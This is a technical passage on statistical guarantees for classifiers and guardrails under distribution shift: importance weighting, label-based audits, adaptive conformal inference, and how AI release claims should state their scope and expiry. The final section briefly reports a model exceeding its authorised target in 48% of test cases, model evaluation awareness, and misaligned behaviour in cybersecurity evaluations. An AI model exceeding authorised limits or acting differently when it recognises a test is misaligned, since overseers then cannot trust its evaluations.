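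The model's task was to identify what users of an automated assistant wanted. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the purposes on the model's list. When these rose to 30% of traffic, precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%, below the target of 90%. Only the share of each kind of request had changed, and requests within each kind looked the same as before, so weights could make the certificate valid again. With exact weights, precision was 93.5%, but the guardrail let through answers to only 45.5% of requests. When a classifier estimated the weights, the guardrail let through answers to 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, which missed the target.

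One drawback of exact weights is the loss of calibration data. If 6.25% of calibration requests and 30% of deployment requests are out of scope, rejection sampling keeps every out-of-scope calibration request but only about one in six of the others. This leaves about a fifth of the calibration data.

Priye and colleagues then turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. In this conditional shift, every density ratio is 1, so reweighting changes nothing. At a severity of 5%, recalibration on new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, and the model answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the guardrail certified nothing. That is the right outcome for a 90% target, because raising the threshold doesn't help if a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong.

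Ideally, a monitor raises an alarm before users receive many wrong answers. The monitor in the experiment labelled 5% of traffic and checked for a change at 40 checkpoints. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

### What fresh labels restore

Labelled cases from Q remove the need for assumptions about the shift, because the original proofs apply with Q in place of P. Suppose the hospital adopts its new definition of disease, which raises the classifier's error to 16%. If a radiologist diagnoses a random sample of 300 scans under that definition, the classifier should misread about 48 of them. Its error at the hospital is then at most 20% with 95% confidence, by the binomial bound.

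The cost rises when the guarantee has to hold for each class separately. Han and colleagues, who proved that unlabelled target inputs cannot in general determine useful cutoffs for each class, also give an audit that finds these cutoffs from target labels. For K classes, a miss rate of at most α in each, and a failure probability of δ for the whole audit, it works as follows:

1. For each class c, collect m labelled target cases and compute the score of each with its true label.
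2. Give each class a failure probability of δ/(2K).
3. If (1 − α)ᵐ is larger than δ/(2K), there are too few cases. Set the cutoff for this class to infinity, so that every prediction set includes it.
4. Otherwise, take the k-th smallest score as the cutoff, where k is the smallest number for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with probability at most δ/(2K).

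The cutoff is too low only if at least k of the m scores lie below the true 1 − α quantile, which step 4 makes unlikely. The audit is valid for any number of labels, but it is useless with too few.

For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the cutoffs become finite at 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in all. Accurate cutoffs take more labels, and Han and colleagues prove that the number per class must grow like log K / ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the permitted error in the cutoff. Adding classes therefore raises the number per class only slightly, while halving the error quadruples it.

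When labels arrive at random, more of them are needed, because examples of rare classes accumulate slowly. In a simulation with 345 classes, the audit needed 91 labels per class. When the most common classes were ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the classes still had fewer than 91 after 31,395 labels. The hospital needs 217 scans with disease, and Han and colleagues' general formula, which leaves a large margin for unlucky draws, gives 2,170 as the number of random scans required to collect them.

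They tried the audit on models that recognise human actions from skeleton movements, with new people as the target. With source labels alone, average coverage of the six weakest classes was 79.3%. Ordinary conformal calibration with 19 target labels per class reached only 75.7%, and it needed about 42 per class to overtake the source labels. For a moderate shift like this one, many source labels can give better coverage than a few target labels, although only the target labels come with a guarantee. The audit's guarantee holds for all 60 classes at once, which made its prediction sets larger than those from ordinary target calibration, by a factor of 4.4 with 79 labels per class and 2.3 with 149.

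*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer labels. The method splits the labelled target sample in two. One part trains an audit model, which predicts whether the old model classifies a given input correctly. The method then either uses these predictions to correct the old model's probabilities or sets different cutoffs for inputs on which the old model seems unreliable. The other part calibrates the prediction sets. Because that part comes from Q, average coverage reaches the required level under any shift, even if the audit model is poor.

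Some of the experiments used tissue images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the old model's training images and 10% from another, with 200 to 2,000 target labels. The audited sets and ordinary conformal sets calibrated on the same target images both reached 90% coverage on average, but the ordinary sets covered too few of the images on which the old model was unreliable. The audited sets covered more of those images and were about the same size.

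Coverage for the unreliable cases has a guarantee only as good as the audit model. In the version with separate cutoffs, the possible shortfall for a group is

(1 + α) × (share of cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the group).

If a fifth of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, coverage of the unreliable cases could be 11 points below a 90% target. The basic guarantee is an average, so the prediction sets could also miss every case of a disease that appears in 2% of scans. Han and colleagues' audit rules this out but needs many more labels.

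A system that meets its precision target may also fail to be certified because there are too few fresh labels. Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled answers a guardrail needs for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision with 95% confidence. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179. Certifying 50 groups of users at once requires 450 labelled answers per group at that error rate, and 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

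### Adjusting the cutoff after every case

If the true label becomes known after each case, a method can correct itself as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple way to do this. For case t, the cutoff is the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores, and after the label arrives the method updates α_t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

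Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a success makes it slightly smaller. With α = 2% and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.49 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.01.

The long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of cases. The proof is short:

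1. If α_t is below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss, so α_t rises. If α_t is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. Each step is smaller than γ. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses).
3. Since α_{T+1} can't leave the range in step 1, the average miss rate over T cases differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

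The proof uses no probability, so the result holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. For the hospital, with α₁ = α = 2%, the bound in step 3 is 197/T, which is about 20 percentage points after 1,000 scans and one point after 19,700. Nearly all of that allowance is for sets larger than necessary. Step 2 gives a much tighter limit on misses alone, at most 0.02T + 5 in T scans.

The limit of five extra misses can hold even if the sets are never useful. Suppose every set that leaves out a label leaves out the true one. The method misses the first five scans, returns both labels for about 45 scans, and misses one. It then repeats a cycle of 49 scans with both labels followed by one miss. The long-run miss rate is exactly 2%, even though every set that gives the hospital any information is wrong.

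The first cases have no protection because the method can adjust its cutoff only after a miss is found. At the hospital, it also needs a radiologist's diagnosis of every scan. If a diagnosis takes a week and the hospital reads 1,000 scans in that time, all 1,000 get sets based on the old cutoff, and the limit of five extra misses no longer applies.

A single irreversible failure is a worse problem, because the method corrects for a miss only by being more cautious later. That keeps the average on target but doesn't help the patient whose cancer it missed. If an AI agent causes a disaster on its tenth task, there may be no later tasks to average over. The Bayesian harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues apply to each action, but they require the true theory to be among the candidate theories.

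The method can work well when there is enough feedback and individual errors are tolerable. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage over two-year periods varied no more than it would have if each interval had missed independently with a probability of 10%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, this was true even through the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals with a fixed α_t failed.

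Later work has improved the method's short-run behaviour. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over short periods without assuming the size of the shift is known, though the bounds depend on how smoothly the scores are distributed. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method builds each set so that it adapts faster. The long-run guarantee still holds because its proof depends only on the record of hits and misses.

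Holding the average so close to its target makes coverage less accurate even when nothing shifts. Over 10,000 independent cases, an ideal method with exactly a 10% chance of missing each one would miss about 1,000, give or take 30. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step keeps the number of misses within a fixed distance of the target however long it runs, so it must keep raising and lowering coverage to cancel out chance variation. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) found in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can guarantee a miss rate within a constant times 1/√T of its target on every sequence and still do about as well as split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data. Any guarantee that tightens faster than 1/√T makes coverage on i.i.d. data less accurate. Their method runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next miss or success could break the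 guarantee.

### A test on data from the pandemic

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested prediction sets with a 90% coverage target on eight supply-chain tasks. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated the sets on records from February to July 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later records. Coverage collapsed on three tasks and fell by less than 20 percentage points on the other five, including a drop of only 0.1 points in predicting the sales office. The last column of the table comes from a separate, smaller set of runs.

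| What the model predicts | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Gain from adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 47.5 points |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.8 points |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 60.0 points |

Adaptive conformal inference recovered much of the coverage, mainly by returning very large sets. For the sales group, a set contained 74% to 89% of the 459 labels. According to Lee, only the sets for shipping conditions were still usable, and they contained about 30% of the 45 labels.

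Standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, and the strength of their signals had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage (0.19 at most), so they did not show which tasks were losing coverage. A better warning sign was how much a model relied on a single input feature, which Lee could measure before deployment. Across 16 tasks, this reliance had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The correlation was this strong for gradient-boosted decision trees, the kind of model in the main experiments, but much weaker for neural networks.

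In some systems, adjusting a threshold is not enough. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* considers how grid operators check whether the failure of any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every line is slow, so a quick score decides which ones to skip. The aim was that at most 15% of the skipped failures would cause an overload. On two of three test grids, a threshold set from historical data let the rate reach 50% to 86%. On one of these, an adaptive threshold couldn't get it below about 50%, because under stress the score predicted no overload for 97% of the failures that caused one. The proof for adaptive conformal inference relies on being able to fall back on the set of all labels, which always contains the right one. The only equivalent here is to run the full calculation for every line.

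The paper's own method runs the full calculation on a small random sample of failures in every control window, the period between one control decision and the next. It then uses those results to set the threshold, so its guarantee holds under any shift. On the three grids, it avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations.

### What a release claim should state

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards. How tightly this result limits Astra's true rate depends on the number of cases. Zero failures in 100 independent cases would limit the rate to 3%, and zero in 1,000 would limit it to 0.3%, but only for tasks like those in the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the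 card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this lack of failures together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

A release claim should therefore say which distribution it covers, starting with where the prompts came from. For one comparison of its models, OpenAI says it used challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers. The two sources probably have different harm rates, and separate figures would let a reader calculate the rate for another mix. For example, if the rate is at most 0.01% on ordinary requests and 1% on attacks, and attacks make up at most 2% of traffic, the overall rate is at most 0.03%.

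The claim should also define what counts as a single trial. In Kaur's example, from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, four of 328 prompts led to a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt. Readers can't calculate the rate per response without knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harms and an exact number of trials.

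The assumptions that connect a release test to deployment include that the model responds to test prompts as it does to real ones and that the mix of requests will stay within stated limits. If the developers write these assumptions down, other people can look for evidence against them. Kaur also wants developers to publish the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before they run the test, so that they can't adjust the claim to fit the result.

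Finally, a claim needs an expiry date, because Q keeps changing after the test. The power-grid certificate lasts for one control window. AI developers seldom get fresh labels that often, but they can name events that would end a claim early, such as new tools for the model, a new group of users or an incident that contradicts an assumption. Incidents can change a developer's risk assessment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

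A claim with all these parts can still be short, as in this example: "We drew 3,000 requests at random from last month's traffic and ran each one once. Reviewers found no harmful responses. With 95% confidence, the model responds harmfully to fewer than one in 1,000 such requests, provided it behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. This claim expires in three months, or sooner if the model gains access to new tools."
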